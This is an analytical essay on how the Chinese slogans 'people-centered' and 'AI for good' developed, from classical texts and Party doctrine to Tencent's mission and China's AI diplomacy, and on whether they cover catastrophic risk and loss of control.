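# "People-centered" and "AI for good": a Chinese framing of AI safety

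## The slogan and the question it raises

"People-centered" (以人为本, *yi ren wei ben*) and "AI for good" (智能向善, *zhineng xiang shan*) are four-character phrases that Chinese officials pair when they describe how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence. Literally, the first means "taking people as the root" and the second "intelligence directed toward the good". Each was used separately before officials paired them, the first in Chinese political language and the second partly in the technology industry.

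The pair appears most often in diplomacy, in position papers and statements at the United Nations. State newspapers repeat and explain it, an internet conference has taken it as its theme, and scholars build arguments on it. One Chinese journal article, *“以人为本”推动“智能向善”治理逻辑的文明叙事* (roughly, "the civilizational narrative of 'people-centered' promoting 'AI for good'"), treats the first phrase as the means and the second as the end. English translations vary. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026), a report on a technical guideline from China's cybersecurity standards committee, uses "human-centered" alongside "AI for good" and "human leadership over AI systems".

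A foreign reader could take "people-centered" and "AI for good" for the Chinese version of AI safety, or for a promise of public benefits such as better hospitals. The phrases may mean both. Anyone worried about the worst outcomes needs to know whether they can cover the risk that AI kills a great many people or escapes human control, and whether Chinese institutions use them that way.

### The pairing since 2022

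The arms control department of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists China's positions on AI on the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Issues* page. The oldest entry, a paper on AI ethics from November 2022, is an early official use of "people-centered" and "AI for good" together. Xinhua (2022), the state news agency, reported that China submitted the paper to arms control diplomats in Geneva on 16 November, at a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, spoke for it.

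Both halves of the slogan appear in one sentence of the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), which says China is "advocating a people-centered approach and the principle of AI for good" as part of its commitment to "a community with a shared future for mankind". The last phrase is the standard name for Xi Jinping's vision of international cooperation, and Chinese scholars readily connect it to AI, as in the title of Zhu and Chen's *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*. Later, without using the slogan, the position paper asks governments to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios", to build an early warning mechanism, and to require developers to avoid "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences" and to keep AI always under human control.

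The central document, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), came eleven months later. The ministry's website dates it to 20 October 2023, about two weeks before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The text is short, with a preamble and eleven proposals addressed to all countries, and Xi has since spoken of it as his own. The two halves of the slogan appear in separate proposals, with another proposal between them.

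Under the first proposal, countries should "uphold a people-centered approach in developing AI" (in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text). AI development should aim at human wellbeing, on the premise of "ensuring social security and respecting the rights and interests of humanity". AI should also help to solve problems of climate change and biodiversity. Under the third proposal, countries "must adhere to the principle of developing AI for good". They are to respect international law, align AI with a list of common values that begins with peace and development, and act together against "misuse and malicious use" by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs. Major powers should also be prudent with military AI.

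The Chinese text of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* uses the same verb, 应坚持 ("should uphold"), for both principles. It therefore doesn't support reading the English "should" and "must" as a sign that the duty to develop AI for good is the heavier one. Only the nouns differ: "people-centered" is a 理念, a guiding idea, and "AI for good" is a 宗旨, a purpose.

The rest of the Initiative goes well beyond the slogan. The proposal between the two halves of the slogan defends national sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Others assert every country's equal right to develop AI, oppose exclusive blocs and disruption of the supply chain, and call for privacy, non-discrimination and ethics review. The fifth proposal calls for tests graded by level of risk and for research and development organizations to ensure human control.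 The last supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. China still stands by the text, which it submitted two years later to a UN panel on science and technology in Geneva as *Contribution by China* (2025).

By November 2024, the two phrases had become a conference theme. The World Internet Conference, which China hosts each year in the town of Wuzhen, met under the title "Embracing a People-centered and AI-for-good Digital Future". Together, the phrases now described a digital future in general.

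The wording then shifted. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, kept 以人为本 but followed it with 向上向善, which his translators rendered as "for the positive and for good". Xinhua's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026) used the new wording within a week. Chen (2026), a vice president of Fudan University, still used the older wording in *AI for good, co-creating the future*, written for the same conference, which paired "a people-centered approach" with "the underlying principle of AI for good".

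### Catastrophic risk, loss of control and *anquan*

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or of people permanently losing control over their society. People might cause such harm by misusing AI, for instance to design a pathogen, or AI systems might cause it themselves. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) belongs to the second category and means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. It is not always catastrophic. A trading program that its owner cannot halt for ten minutes is out of control, but it may only lose money. The worry is about systems so capable that nobody could halt them later.

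Chinese officials do use the term "loss of control". Xi spoke in Shanghai of measures to "forestall loss of control", and the term appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guidance document from the cybersecurity standards committee.

The word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security", and official translators render it differently. In the Initiative, the principle 发展和安全并重, literally "development and *anquan* carry equal weight", is translated as "equal emphasis on development and security". In Xi's speech, the same characters are translated as "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The second translation also omits the equal weight given to development, so the principle reads in English simply as a commitment to safety.

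A stranger example is "social security" in the first proposal, which does not refer to pensions. It translates 社会安全, the *anquan* of society, which could mean that people are safe from harm, that public order holds, or both. "Controllable" (可控), a standing demand of Chinese AI policy, is just as ambiguous. It can refer to people's ability to stop a system, political control, cybersecurity, or domestic ownership of the technology. Readers can therefore tell very little from an English quotation in which a Chinese official calls for "safe and controllable AI" unless they look for the harm the official has in mind.

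### How norms travel

The slogan is an example of framing, which means choosing words and emphasis that make some features of an issue more prominent than others. Framing can make an idea from elsewhere seem homegrown, and political scientists have studied the effects of this.

The standard account is Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004). Acharya argued that local actors usually rework a foreign idea until it fits what they already believe, a process he called localization. He was objecting to a picture in which outside campaigners bring good global norms and local people either accept them or resist out of backwardness. He took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, where rulers borrowed the Hindu notion of a universal sovereign because it raised their authority, but kept the older belief that a ruler's power came from his own spiritual energy.

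According to Acharya, wholesale adoption of an outside norm, or displacement, happens when people within a society have already lost faith in the local norm. The campaign against foot-binding succeeded in China because Chinese reformers were already pressing for better treatment of women. Rejection happens when the outside norm conflicts with one central to a group's identity, as when Kenyan nationalists in the 1930s defended female circumcision as part of their culture against an attempt to ban it. Localization is most likely between these two cases, when people think their beliefs are sound but too narrow for a new problem.

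Several conditions then help it along:

- Part of the existing order must still be strong and legitimate.
- There must be credible local advocates whom nobody takes for agents of outsiders, and a society with a reputation for being unique offers better prospects.
- The foreign norm must leave room for grafting, which means attaching it to a local norm that already demands something similar, and for pruning, which means cutting away what does not fit.
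- The local norms should stand to win wider recognition abroad through the association.

One of his examples is close to the Chinese case. In the late Soviet Union, supporters of a purely defensive military posture, an idea then current in the West, looked for a defensive tradition in Soviet history. Finding one allowed them to reassure critics that they were not copying foreigners.

China seems to fit these conditions well. It has a strong official vocabulary and a settled sense of its own distinctiveness, and its diplomats want the vocabulary to gain recognition at the UN. But concern about control of AI may not have been a foreign import in any simple sense, since Chinese diplomats wrote human control and worst-case scenarios into a paper a year before Bletchley. That is consistent with Acharya's theory, because he allows that a "local" norm may itself be an earlier borrowing. A more serious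 problem is the lack of institutional evidence. Acharya measured localization by new tasks, policy instruments and bodies in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, rather than by what officials said, so a slogan repeated at ten conferences is not yet evidence of it. ASEAN's members set up security dialogues in response to one imported idea, but produced only weak instruments in response to another that threatened their rule against interfering in each other's affairs.

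The argument about China is about pruning, which Acharya says a norm must survive "without compromising its core attributes". If Chinese officials adopted the idea of AI safety but removed the possibility of catastrophe, the result is a different norm, though perhaps a good one, about privacy, fairness and access.

### A test in four parts

To tell the two apart takes a test. The one applied from here on comes neither from Acharya nor from any Chinese text; it was built for this purpose. A framing carries catastrophic-risk content if a speaker who uses it can do four things with it:

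1. name the harm,
2. give a reason to prevent it,
3. rank it against the benefits of AI,
4. support a duty or a limit.

This invented sentence has all four parts: "AI must serve the people, so no company may release a system that people cannot shut down, however much money it would earn." The harm is a system that people cannot shut down, and the limit is that no company may release one. "However much money it would earn" ranks that limit above profit. The people-centered opening, "AI must serve the people," supplies the reason.

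The same opening can also lead to a different conclusion, as in "AI must serve the people, so every village should have an AI clinic." This is just as faithful to the slogan but has nothing to do with catastrophe. The opening alone gives a reason without specifying what it is a reason for.

The Global AI Governance Initiative gets a mixed result on this test. It mentions "unpredictable risks" without saying which. It comes closer to naming a harm when it mentions terrorist misuse, though it gives no idea of the scale, and closer still when it demands that AI stay under human control, which implies that the harm is loss of control. It gives a reason in the preamble, which states that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity". Its ranking of safety and development is muddled. If the safety of society is the *premise* (前提, a precondition) of people-centered development, it should come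 first, yet the preamble gives development and *anquan* equal weight. The Initiative gives developers a duty to keep AI under human control but doesn't say what they must do if they cannot.

The Initiative's human control requirement would be unchanged without the words "people-centered" and "AI for good." Only the clause on terrorists and criminals depends directly on one half of the slogan. A document can thus pass a good part of the test while its slogan passes very little of it, and it is easy to credit the slogan with the document's merits.

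### Vehicle or substitute

One answer is that the slogan gives Chinese officials a local way to argue for safety. An official who wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities gains little by citing the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. If he argues instead that a people-centered approach requires the tests, he is using language his superiors have already endorsed, and anyone who objects has to explain why people should not come first. On this view, the slogan's vagueness is useful because officials can add new content under an approved heading.

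*We will work with global community on AI*, an article by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the week after Bletchley, called for "people-centered AI in an industry with strict risk controls". *放心与放大*, a booklet on AI for good by Yang Qingfeng and his co-authors at Fudan University, centers on two ideas, putting people at ease and enlarging what they can do. It includes sections on the AI risks that humanity faces and on value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's aims to match human values. Xi mentioned the "for good" direction of AI and the prevention of loss of control in the same sentence.

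The other answer is that the slogan is a substitute for safety. It sounds like a response to the fear of dangerous AI, but a government can satisfy it in full by spreading AI faster and more evenly. The best evidence is how speakers explain the phrase when they have room to. In Global Times' *China's 'people-centered, AI-for-good' principles shine at WIC Wuzhen Summit* (2024), the dangers are hegemony, a widening gap in wealth, and AI becoming "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", and the remedies are access and an end to monopolies. In a statement at the United Nations, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained the people-centered approach as letting all countries share in the benefits of AI and drive their own development. Xinhua illustrated the 2026 wording with AI clinics in Saudi Arabia and driverless vehicles in Singapore's logistics industry. It repeated Xi's call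 for AI that is "secure and controllable" but left out his words on loss of control.

Both answers rest on limited evidence. Much of the support for the vehicle answer is that the slogan and a sentence about risk appear in the same text, and nothing shows that one led to the other. Much of the support for the substitute answer comes from newspapers and from speeches aimed at developing countries, for which access to AI is a pressing concern and not a diversion. A short commentary that omits extinction is weak evidence of what regulators do.

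The answers are also compatible with each other. The same four characters could help a standards engineer justify a shutdown requirement and help an ambassador change the subject. A case where benefit and safety conflict would distinguish between the answers, such as a Chinese authority holding back a useful and profitable system and citing either half of the slogan as its reason. Without such a case, the wording of standards and rules is better evidence than any speech, because somebody has to comply with it.

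## What "people-centered" means

The phrase "people-centered" (以人为本) is more than two thousand years older than "AI for good". Chinese writers have applied it to government, economic growth, law and now machines, with different commitments each time. Only its application to machines leads directly to human control of AI.

### The *Guanzi* and Mencius

The classical source is the *Guanzi*, a collection of political writings named after Guan Zhong, chief minister of the state of Qi for forty years until his death in 645 BC. The relevant chapter advises rulers on how to become a hegemon, the ruler who dominates the others. Such a ruler starts by taking people as the root, because the state's security depends on keeping that root in order.

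The *Guanzi* recommends light taxes, full granaries and care for orphans and the sick. Qi Zhixiang's study of the book's thought, *以人為本* (2021), concluded that it recommends these as a way for the ruler to win people over and so dominate the realm. One passage that Qi quotes advises the ruler to go against people's natural wishes. He should teach them to toil, though they want ease, because this makes the state rich, and teach them to die, though they want to live, because this makes it feared. In its original setting, then, taking people as the root was compatible with sacrificing their comfort and their lives for the state.

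The *Guanzi* also refers to a ruler's subjects, not to human beings in general. In *“人本”与“民本”* (2005), Li Cunshan, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, points out that ancient writers used 人 (*ren*, human beings) and 民 (*min*, the common people) interchangeably, and that 以人为本 in old texts mostly meant 以民为本, "taking the common people as the root". In one Tang dynasty memorial, the writer apparently used *ren* only because *min* was taboo, as it was part of an earlier emperor's name, Li Shimin.

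The wider tradition is called *minben* (民本, "the people as root"), after a line in the *Book of Documents*: the people are the root of the state, and when the root is firm the state is at peace. Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, ranked the people first in importance, the altars of soil and grain (which stood for the state) second, and the ruler last. He concluded that killing a tyrant was not regicide, because a tyrant had already forfeited his title, and that ministers from the ruler's own family could replace a ruler who ignored repeated warnings about a grave fault.

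Mencius gave the people no part in governing. Li, following the reformer Liang Qichao's use of Lincoln's phrase, writes that the tradition had government of the people and for the people but never by the people. He sees the tradition's spirit in a couplet from a Qing emperor's living quarters: one man governs the realm, but the realm does not exist to serve one man. Some still defend the tradition as a model of government. The post *minben as an alternative to liberal democracy*, on the political science blog The Loop, connects it with consultation, government by a technocratic elite, and "collectivism, order, stability and harmony".

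### Hu's doctrine and Xi's wording

Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, made 以人为本 a national slogan. In his report to the Party's 2007 congress, *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (Hu, 2007), he conceded that growth had come at "an excessively high cost of resources and the environment" and listed unsolved problems in jobs, housing, health care and work safety. His remedy was the Scientific Outlook on Development, a doctrine with development as its "essence" and "putting people first as its core". Officials were to protect people's rights and interests, pursue prosperity for all and let everyone share the fruits of growth.

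Development remained the Party's "top priority" in the same passage. Officials put people first when deciding the purpose of growth, but they did not question whether to pursue it. China Daily's *Report Interpretation* (2007) praised the doctrine as the "rediscovery of man" and illustrated it with per capita statistics, which looked poor because China's achievements were divided by a population of 1.3 billion.

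In the official English version of his report, Hu promises development "for the people, by the people and with the people sharing in its fruits". Where the English has "by", which seems to be the preposition Li found missing, the standard Chinese formula has 依靠, "to rely on". Relying on the people's strength for development falls short of letting them decide its course.

Xi then replaced Hu's 人 with 人民 (*renmin*). In a text carried by China Daily (2023), he dates his own "vision of people-centered development" to a Party plenum on 29 October 2015. The Chinese phrase is 以人民为中心, "taking the people as the center". Zhang Fuwen (2025), in *新时代以人民为中心理论向度的体系化探析*, calls it the core value of Xi Jinping Thought, the official name for Xi's doctrine. Lü Yaolong and Shi Taiwen (2024), in *以人为本思想的内涵演化*, treat the change as a development of one idea. Using the reports of the Party's congresses, they divide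 the meaning of 以人为本 into three periods: relying on the people to take and hold power, relying on them to build a prosperous country, and, under Xi, putting them above all else.

### Human beings and "the people"

人 means any human being, while 人民 is a political category whose membership somebody has to decide. Yang Jinhai (2008), in *“以人为本”与“为人民服务”辨析*, compared Hu's slogan with Mao's "serve the people" (为人民服务). Yang was a senior official of the Central Compilation and Translation Bureau, the Party body that translated Marx. He wrote that 人民 in Mao's phrase was defined against "the enemy". The category has since widened to everyone who contributes to building socialism, including the new business and professional strata. It now covers nearly the whole population, though membership still depends on taking part.

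Yang thought that 以人为本 went further than Mao's phrase "serve the people" because it included human rights, each person's full development, relations with other countries and the interests of later generations. He said outright that Mao's phrase could not cover these.

These distinctions disappear in English translation. "People-centered" is the usual translation of both Xi's 以人民为中心 and the 以人为本 used in China's AI diplomacy, including the Global AI Governance Initiative. *以人民为中心* (Yang Bin et al., 2026), an article on the reforms of the current five-year plan, has "People-centered" in its English title. Globethics, an online library, lists Li's essay and Yang Jinhai's article under the same English title, "Human-oriented and People-oriented", although Li compares human beings with subjects and Yang compares Hu's slogan with Mao's.

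The difference between the two nouns matters in practice for catastrophic risk. An engineered virus would kill foreigners, prisoners and people not yet born, all of whom are 人 whether or not they count as 人民. Chinese officials chose the wider word, 人, for AI. They may have done so because 人民 sounds too much like domestic politics to work at the UN, but others can still hold them to the wider meaning.

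### Three readings

Modern Chinese authors use 以人为本 in three ways, depending on what they contrast "people" with. The phrase is about welfare when the contrast is with output or profit, and about the rights of persons when the contrast is with the state. When the contrast is with gods, animals and machines, it is about human primacy, the idea that human beings come before anything they use or make. The table applies the four-part test to each reading.

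| | Welfare | Rights | Human primacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Poverty, illness, accidents, mass death | Surveillance, unfair decisions, killing of innocents | Machines that override or escape human judgment |
| Reason | Policy exists to improve people's lives | Each person has a worth that others may not trade away | People have worth in themselves and machines are tools |
| Ranking | Weighs the harm against the benefits of AI | Puts the person above the benefits | Puts control above performance |
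| Duty or limit | Spread the benefits, prevent large losses | Do not use AI against persons, allow appeals | Keep every system open to correction and shutdown |

**Welfare** is Hu's reading and the most common in official use. Yang Jinhai describes the change as a move from taking things as the root to taking people as the root. Most of what this reading requires of AI is unrelated to catastrophe, but mass death still matters under it, since the dead have no welfare. Hu counted the victory over the SARS epidemic among the Party's achievements. An official who cared only about welfare would have good reason to stop an AI system from helping someone design a virus worse than SARS.

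A welfare argument weighs benefits against harms, which is difficult when officials disagree about how likely the harms are. Suppose one official thinks a system has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster that kills all 1.4 billion people in China. The expected loss is 1.4 million lives, which would outweigh the benefits of a great many village clinics. If another official puts the chance at one in a hundred million, the expected loss is 14 lives, and the clinics' benefits easily outweigh it. Both officials are being people-centered, but the phrase does not help them settle the probability. Where development is already the top priority, the burden of proof will tend to fall on whoever wants to slow down.

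**Rights** are a firmer barrier, and the Confucian tradition contains ideas that could support them. Mencius said that a good ruler would not kill one innocent person even to gain the whole realm. Li reads this as affirming the value of every life, although he adds that the tradition gave people no civil or political rights and is closer to economic and social ones. Mencius does not weigh lives against benefits at all, but his saying applies less well to AI because it concerns deliberate killing, and a developer who releases a risky system intends no deaths.

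Chinese lawyers have often read 以人为本 as "taking people's rights as the root". Zhang Ligang (2010), who taught jurisprudence at Shandong Police College, called this view very representative in legal scholarship and wrote to refute it. He granted that people need rights to have security and an incentive to produce. But he associated rights-first thinking with nineteenth-century capitalism and argued that it overlooked inequality and the interests of society as a whole. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, China's national textbook on engineering ethics similarly teaches that "obligation precedes rights, the group precedes the individual". The rights reading is therefore contested in China in a way that the welfare reading is not.

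Li uses "humanism" to mean **human primacy**. He cites Confucius, who, when a stable burned down, asked whether anyone was hurt and did not ask about the horses. He also cites the later Mohists, a rival school, who distinguished loving people from loving a horse, because one loves a horse for its use. On this reading, human beings are ends, and the things around them have value through people. Li was not writing about AI, but he warned in 2005 that the modern worship of science and technology tends to turn against the human beings it should serve.

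### The step to human control

The argument from human primacy to human control is short:

1. People have worth in themselves, while a machine has worth through its use to people.
2. People must therefore decide what a machine is for and whether it is doing that properly.
3. They can only make that decision count if they can change what the machine does, and turn it off if need be.
4. A machine that nobody can correct or stop breaks the principle, even before it hurts anyone.

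The other readings cannot support the fourth step on their own. If a system ran the country's hospitals better than any ministry could, and nobody could switch it off, the welfare reading would give no grounds for objection. Anyone who objected would have to add a prediction that the system will one day do harm, and that prediction, even if it is a good one, does not follow from the slogan. *Minben* leaves the same gap. It judges government by what it does for the people and does not require that they do the governing, so it offers no immediate objection to a benevolent machine. The best basis for one within the tradition is Mencius's rule about replacing bad rulers, which presupposes that somebody is still able to replace them.

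The rights reading supports human control over AI only in particular decisions, on behalf of particular people. A person with a right to contest a decision about credit, jobs or prison needs a human who can review and reverse it. But an AI system that copied itself across the world's data centers and did not yet interfere with anyone would not violate that right.

Some people in China would dispute the first step. *The State of AI Ethics Report* mentions Hanniman Huang's proposal to regard AI and robots as a new species that should eventually belong to human society. If machines had worth of their own, people would need a further argument for keeping the power to switch them off. The idea is absent from official Chinese texts and is incompatible with Xi's description of AI as a "trusted tool for humanity".

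A larger limitation is that "human control" doesn't specify which humans. A general directing an obedient AI weapon and a terrorist using an obedient AI laboratory assistant both have the machine under human control. Human primacy therefore rules out loss of control but not misuse. The other two readings are more helpful for misuse, because it harms people's welfare and violates their rights. A speaker who wants "people-centered" to cover all catastrophic risk needs more than one meaning of the phrase, and usually doesn't say which one they are using.

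### "Human-centred" at the OECD and UNESCO

Western governments use a similar phrase just as loosely. *An overview of research on human-centered design* (2023) distinguishes two uses of "human-centered AI". The first comes from product design and means building systems around the people who use them, while policy documents use the term to "bundle a set of moral and human rights principles". The European Union's ethics guidelines, for example, define human-centered AI as AI for which respect for fundamental rights is "paramount".

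The AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, are similar. The 2019 version had a principle called "human-centred values and fairness", under which those who build and run AI systems should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states including China adopted in 2021, is based on human rights and dignity. It also requires human oversight and states that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

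These texts and the Chinese ones both aim at wellbeing and include dignity, privacy, non-discrimination, and some requirement that people stay in charge. The Chinese texts omit democratic values and the idea that a person's rights limit what the state may do with AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative instead uses the phrase "rights and interests of humanity", which an individual could not easily invoke against a ministry. The OECD principles lack China's insistence on sovereignty and on every country's equal right to develop AI. UNESCO's text falls somewhere between the two and includes much more on the needs of poorer countries than the OECD principles do.

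China has also endorsed the other version, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. In 2019 the G20, of which China is a member, adopted non-binding AI principles that were drawn from the OECD's and kept the phrase "democratic values."

The term "human-centred" is little better than "people-centered" at addressing catastrophic risk. When the OECD revised its principles in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens undue harm. This is a real requirement of control, but the OECD put it under robustness, security and safety, and it does not depend on the term "human-centred". The Chinese Initiative's clause on human control likewise does not depend on "people-centered".

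### People and Party

Critics say that "the people" in the Chinese phrase turns out to mean the Party, a defect the OECD's phrase lacks. Decoding China's *People-centred*, an entry in a critical dictionary of Chinese political terms, argues that official usage blurs the distinctions between the individual (人), the people as a collective (人民) and the nationality (民族), to the detriment of individuals and ethnic minorities. It also argues that officials often conflate the people with the Party, as though their interests could not diverge. Among its examples is a Xinhua commentary that described putting people first as part of the Party's "inherent genetic code". In another, from 2024, Global Times used China's "people-centred approach" to technology to rebut foreign critics, accusing them of exaggerating and even inventing the risks.

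Some Chinese scholars endorse the merging of the Party and the people that critics object to. Wang Shikai, in *将人民带回中国政治研究*, defines the people in contemporary China as a single political entity formed by the Party and the masses, and says that the Party shapes the masses into a people. Wang Shaoguang (2021) makes a milder claim in *人民至上*. He writes that "the people" is too abstract to see or touch, and that the term symbolizes that the Party and the People's Republic represent the fundamental interests of the great majority.

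If the merger holds for AI, "AI under human control" starts to mean "AI under the Party's control". The two demands overlap, since the Party cannot stop a system that no human can stop. They differ when the Party fully controls a system but uses it badly. In that case, a people-centered principle would give nobody outside the Party grounds to complain.

The best reply goes back to Marx. Yang Jinhai had two groups of opponents inside the Party. One thought that 以人为本 merely repeated "serve the people", and the other dismissed it as a bourgeois slogan. He answered the second group by arguing that Marxism has its own humanism, whose goal is the free and full development of each person. He rejected the theory of natural rights but thought that the values it defended, such as resistance to royal and divine power, were worth inheriting. He also wrote that there had been a time in the People's Republic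 when people turned pale at the mere mention of "the human", and he counted the neglect of Marxist humanism among the lessons of those years.

This answers the charge about the word, since Yang values 以人为本 entirely because it includes human beings whom 人民 leaves out. But his humanism gives a person no means of holding the Party to it, so the charge about power remains unanswered. Li was bolder and ended his essay by calling for the people to elect, supervise and check those in power. Since 2015, the official vocabulary has moved away from 以人为本 and toward 人民.

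Chen (2026) gives a newer reply, specific to AI, in *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance*, published on the theory page of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. He argues that people-centered AI requires "respecting the primacy of the human person". In his view, developers must protect human dignity, rights and safety throughout research and use, and must not let "algorithmic logic" displace human value judgment. He also says technology must not become a tool for manipulating society or infringing on people's rights. This is only partly convincing as a reply to the critics, since Chen does not name the state among the possible manipulators. But he derives human control from the slogan itself, which few official explanations of the phrase do. He cites Xi's demand that AI be "always under human control" and says that it "requires" respect for human primacy.

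### Humans facing general AI

Chen had a forerunner in Xu Chun, a philosopher at Peking University. Her 2004 paper on the environment, *以人为本与人类中心主义辨析*, argued that a modern 以人为本 should keep the older concerns with dignity, equal rights and individuality and add the survival of humankind as its ultimate concern. She argued that humans are one product of evolution among others, so they are not the center of the universe, only the root of the human world. In her view, people may therefore put themselves first, but "people" has to mean the whole species and its basic needs, not whoever profits from a particular mine or factory.

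Xu's argument applies to AI almost unchanged. An advanced system that endangered everyone would fail a people-centered test however much its owners or its country gained from it. The harm would be extinction, and survival would rank above profit because Xu made it the ultimate concern. However, her principle doesn't assign a duty to anyone in particular.

Chinese scholars have recently applied the species-wide sense of 人 to AI. Some treat increasingly general models as a new kind of intelligent entity opposed to humanity as a whole, and use humanism to work out what people should defend. They worry that such models are hard to explain and control, and accept that catastrophic risks from AI could exceed what existing law can govern. They propose more familiar measures: explainable systems, adaptable laws, cooperation between regions and reliable forecasts of where the technology is going.

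The article on the slogan's "civilizational narrative" makes a Marxist argument. It starts from "real and historical humans", Marx's term for people as they live and work in a given society, and describes AI as a technology that both enables and replaces them. Replacement is a more serious problem than unequal access, the focus of most speeches on the subject, because a person with excellent access to AI can still be replaced by it. But the article proposes no rule for how far replacement may go, and describes its argument as more a reflection on governance than a practical approach.

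## What "AI for good" means

"AI for good" (智能向善) is a much newer phrase than "people-centered". The character 善 (*shan*) means "good", and 向善 means "toward the good". In ordinary Chinese, 向善 describes people. For example, religion is commonly described as 劝人向善, "urging people toward the good". "AI for good" applies 向善 to a technology instead. An internet company was using 向善 this way years before Chinese diplomats did.

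### From Tencent to the Opinions of 2022

Tencent Research Institute is the policy institute of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. The institute's *Tech for Good* dates its project of the same name (科技向善) to 2017. Si Xiao, the institute's head, started the project, according to his profile in CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). The institute defined the phrase as developing and using technology "for a good rather than bad purpose". Under this definition, companies should let new technology benefit most people and build products and services so that people use the technology well rather than misuse it.

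In a report on its twentieth year, Tencent (腾讯, 2019) described 科技向善 as an upgrade of its values to match an upgrade of its business strategy. The phrase became part of the company's mission in November 2019, and Tencent's *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019) announced the change in English. The Chinese version, printed in Tencent's next social responsibility report, is 用户为本，科技向善, literally "users as the root, technology toward the good". The state's 以人为本、智能向善 has the same structure, with people in place of users and intelligence in place of technology. There is no evidence that diplomats copied Tencent's mission statement. Tencent more likely adapted the first half from the state's language, since Hu Jintao had made 以人为本 a national slogan long before.

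Pony Ma, Tencent's founder and a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, submitted a proposal there in March 2019 on technology ethics and 科技向善. According to Huanqiu (环球网, 2019), he asked for ethical guidelines, ethics review and a common global framework for AI ethics. He also wanted safety standards for AI, action against new kinds of AI-related crime, and education to spread 科技向善 throughout society. Seng Yee Lau, a senior Tencent executive, called the proposal the most important of Ma's seven motions that year. Lau (2019) wrote in *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people* that 科技向善 should guide the conduct of the entire industry.

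Three years later the phrase appeared in a top-level Chinese policy document, the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it jointly, and Xinhua published it on 20 March 2022. The document uses 科技向善 twice, first when it lists 推动科技向善、造福人类 ("promoting technology toward the good and benefiting humankind") as one of its purposes, and again when it calls for a culture and safeguards built around 科技向善. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates the phrase as "tech for social good", although the Chinese has no word for "social".

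The Opinions apply to all of science, and they name AI alongside medicine and the life sciences as a field where institutions must set up ethics committees. They include much of what Ma had asked for, such as guidelines, ethics review, legislation and education. Almost anyone drafting a policy on research ethics would have included these, so the overlap is weak evidence of his influence. The order of events makes Tencent a likely source of the wording but doesn't prove that it was.

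Scholars soon applied the phrase to AI. In August 2022, three months before China's position paper on AI ethics, Zhu and Chen cited the Opinions and presented "science and technology for good" as the idea behind China's approach to governing AI.

### A borrowed English name

The English phrase has a separate history. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunication agency, and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions, held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva on 7–9 June 2017. ITU wanted AI to help solve problems of poverty, hunger, health, education and the environment. In *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017), ITU also promised discussion of how to protect against "unintended consequences of advances in AI". When it announced the second summit, ITU emphasized practical applications and near-term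 solutions for sustainable development.

The Chinese phrase does not seem to be a translation of the UN title. The Chinese edition of ITU News (2018) did not use 向善 and called the summit 人工智能造福人类, "AI benefiting humankind". Google (2018) did not use 向善 either when it launched its "AI for Social Good" program in Chinese. It left the program's name in English, under a headline about making AI a "positive energy" (正能量) for society. The Opinions put 向善 and 造福人类 next to each other, as Xi did again in Shanghai in 2026, which suggests that Chinese drafters treat them as two ideas.

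The Chinese wording is homegrown, while the English name was already in use at the UN. Lau's article brings the two together. At a summit in Dubai in spring 2019, he presented "AI for Good" as Tencent's "Technology for Good" applied to AI, and introduced it with the UN's development goals. The match is convenient for a diplomat because the phrase evokes a UN program for foreign audiences and moral vocabulary for Chinese ones.

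The Chinese phrase suggests danger more readily than its English equivalent. "For good" in the UN's sense describes a use, such as predicting famines, and the alternative may be a use that is merely commercial. The Chinese phrase describes moving toward the good, and the alternative to that is moving toward evil. Zhu and Chen wrote of avoiding a "tendency of technology being evil" that leads humanity to a worse world.

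### A technology that people steer

Official writers explain "AI for good" with images of steering. *Steering AI Toward Good and Strengthening the Foundations of Global Governance* (Huang, 2026) reports a conference consensus that a fair governance system would let people "steer artificial intelligence toward good". Huan Yu Ping (2026), a byline in the *People's Daily*, writes of setting AI's 航向, the course of a ship. *用善治引领“智能向善”* (Li Zheng and Zhu Minwu, 2026), a dialogue in the same newspaper, instead compares AI to a thoroughbred that should run both fast and steadily.

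Tencent put the underlying idea most plainly when it said that technology is only a tool and that using it for good is "a conscious choice". On this view, judging an AI system means finding out who is using it and for what purpose. One advantage is that nobody can blame the technology for what people did with it. Lau made the point with a pun, saying that the pivotal word in "artificial intelligence" is "artificial", because responsible AI depends on human reflection and intervention.

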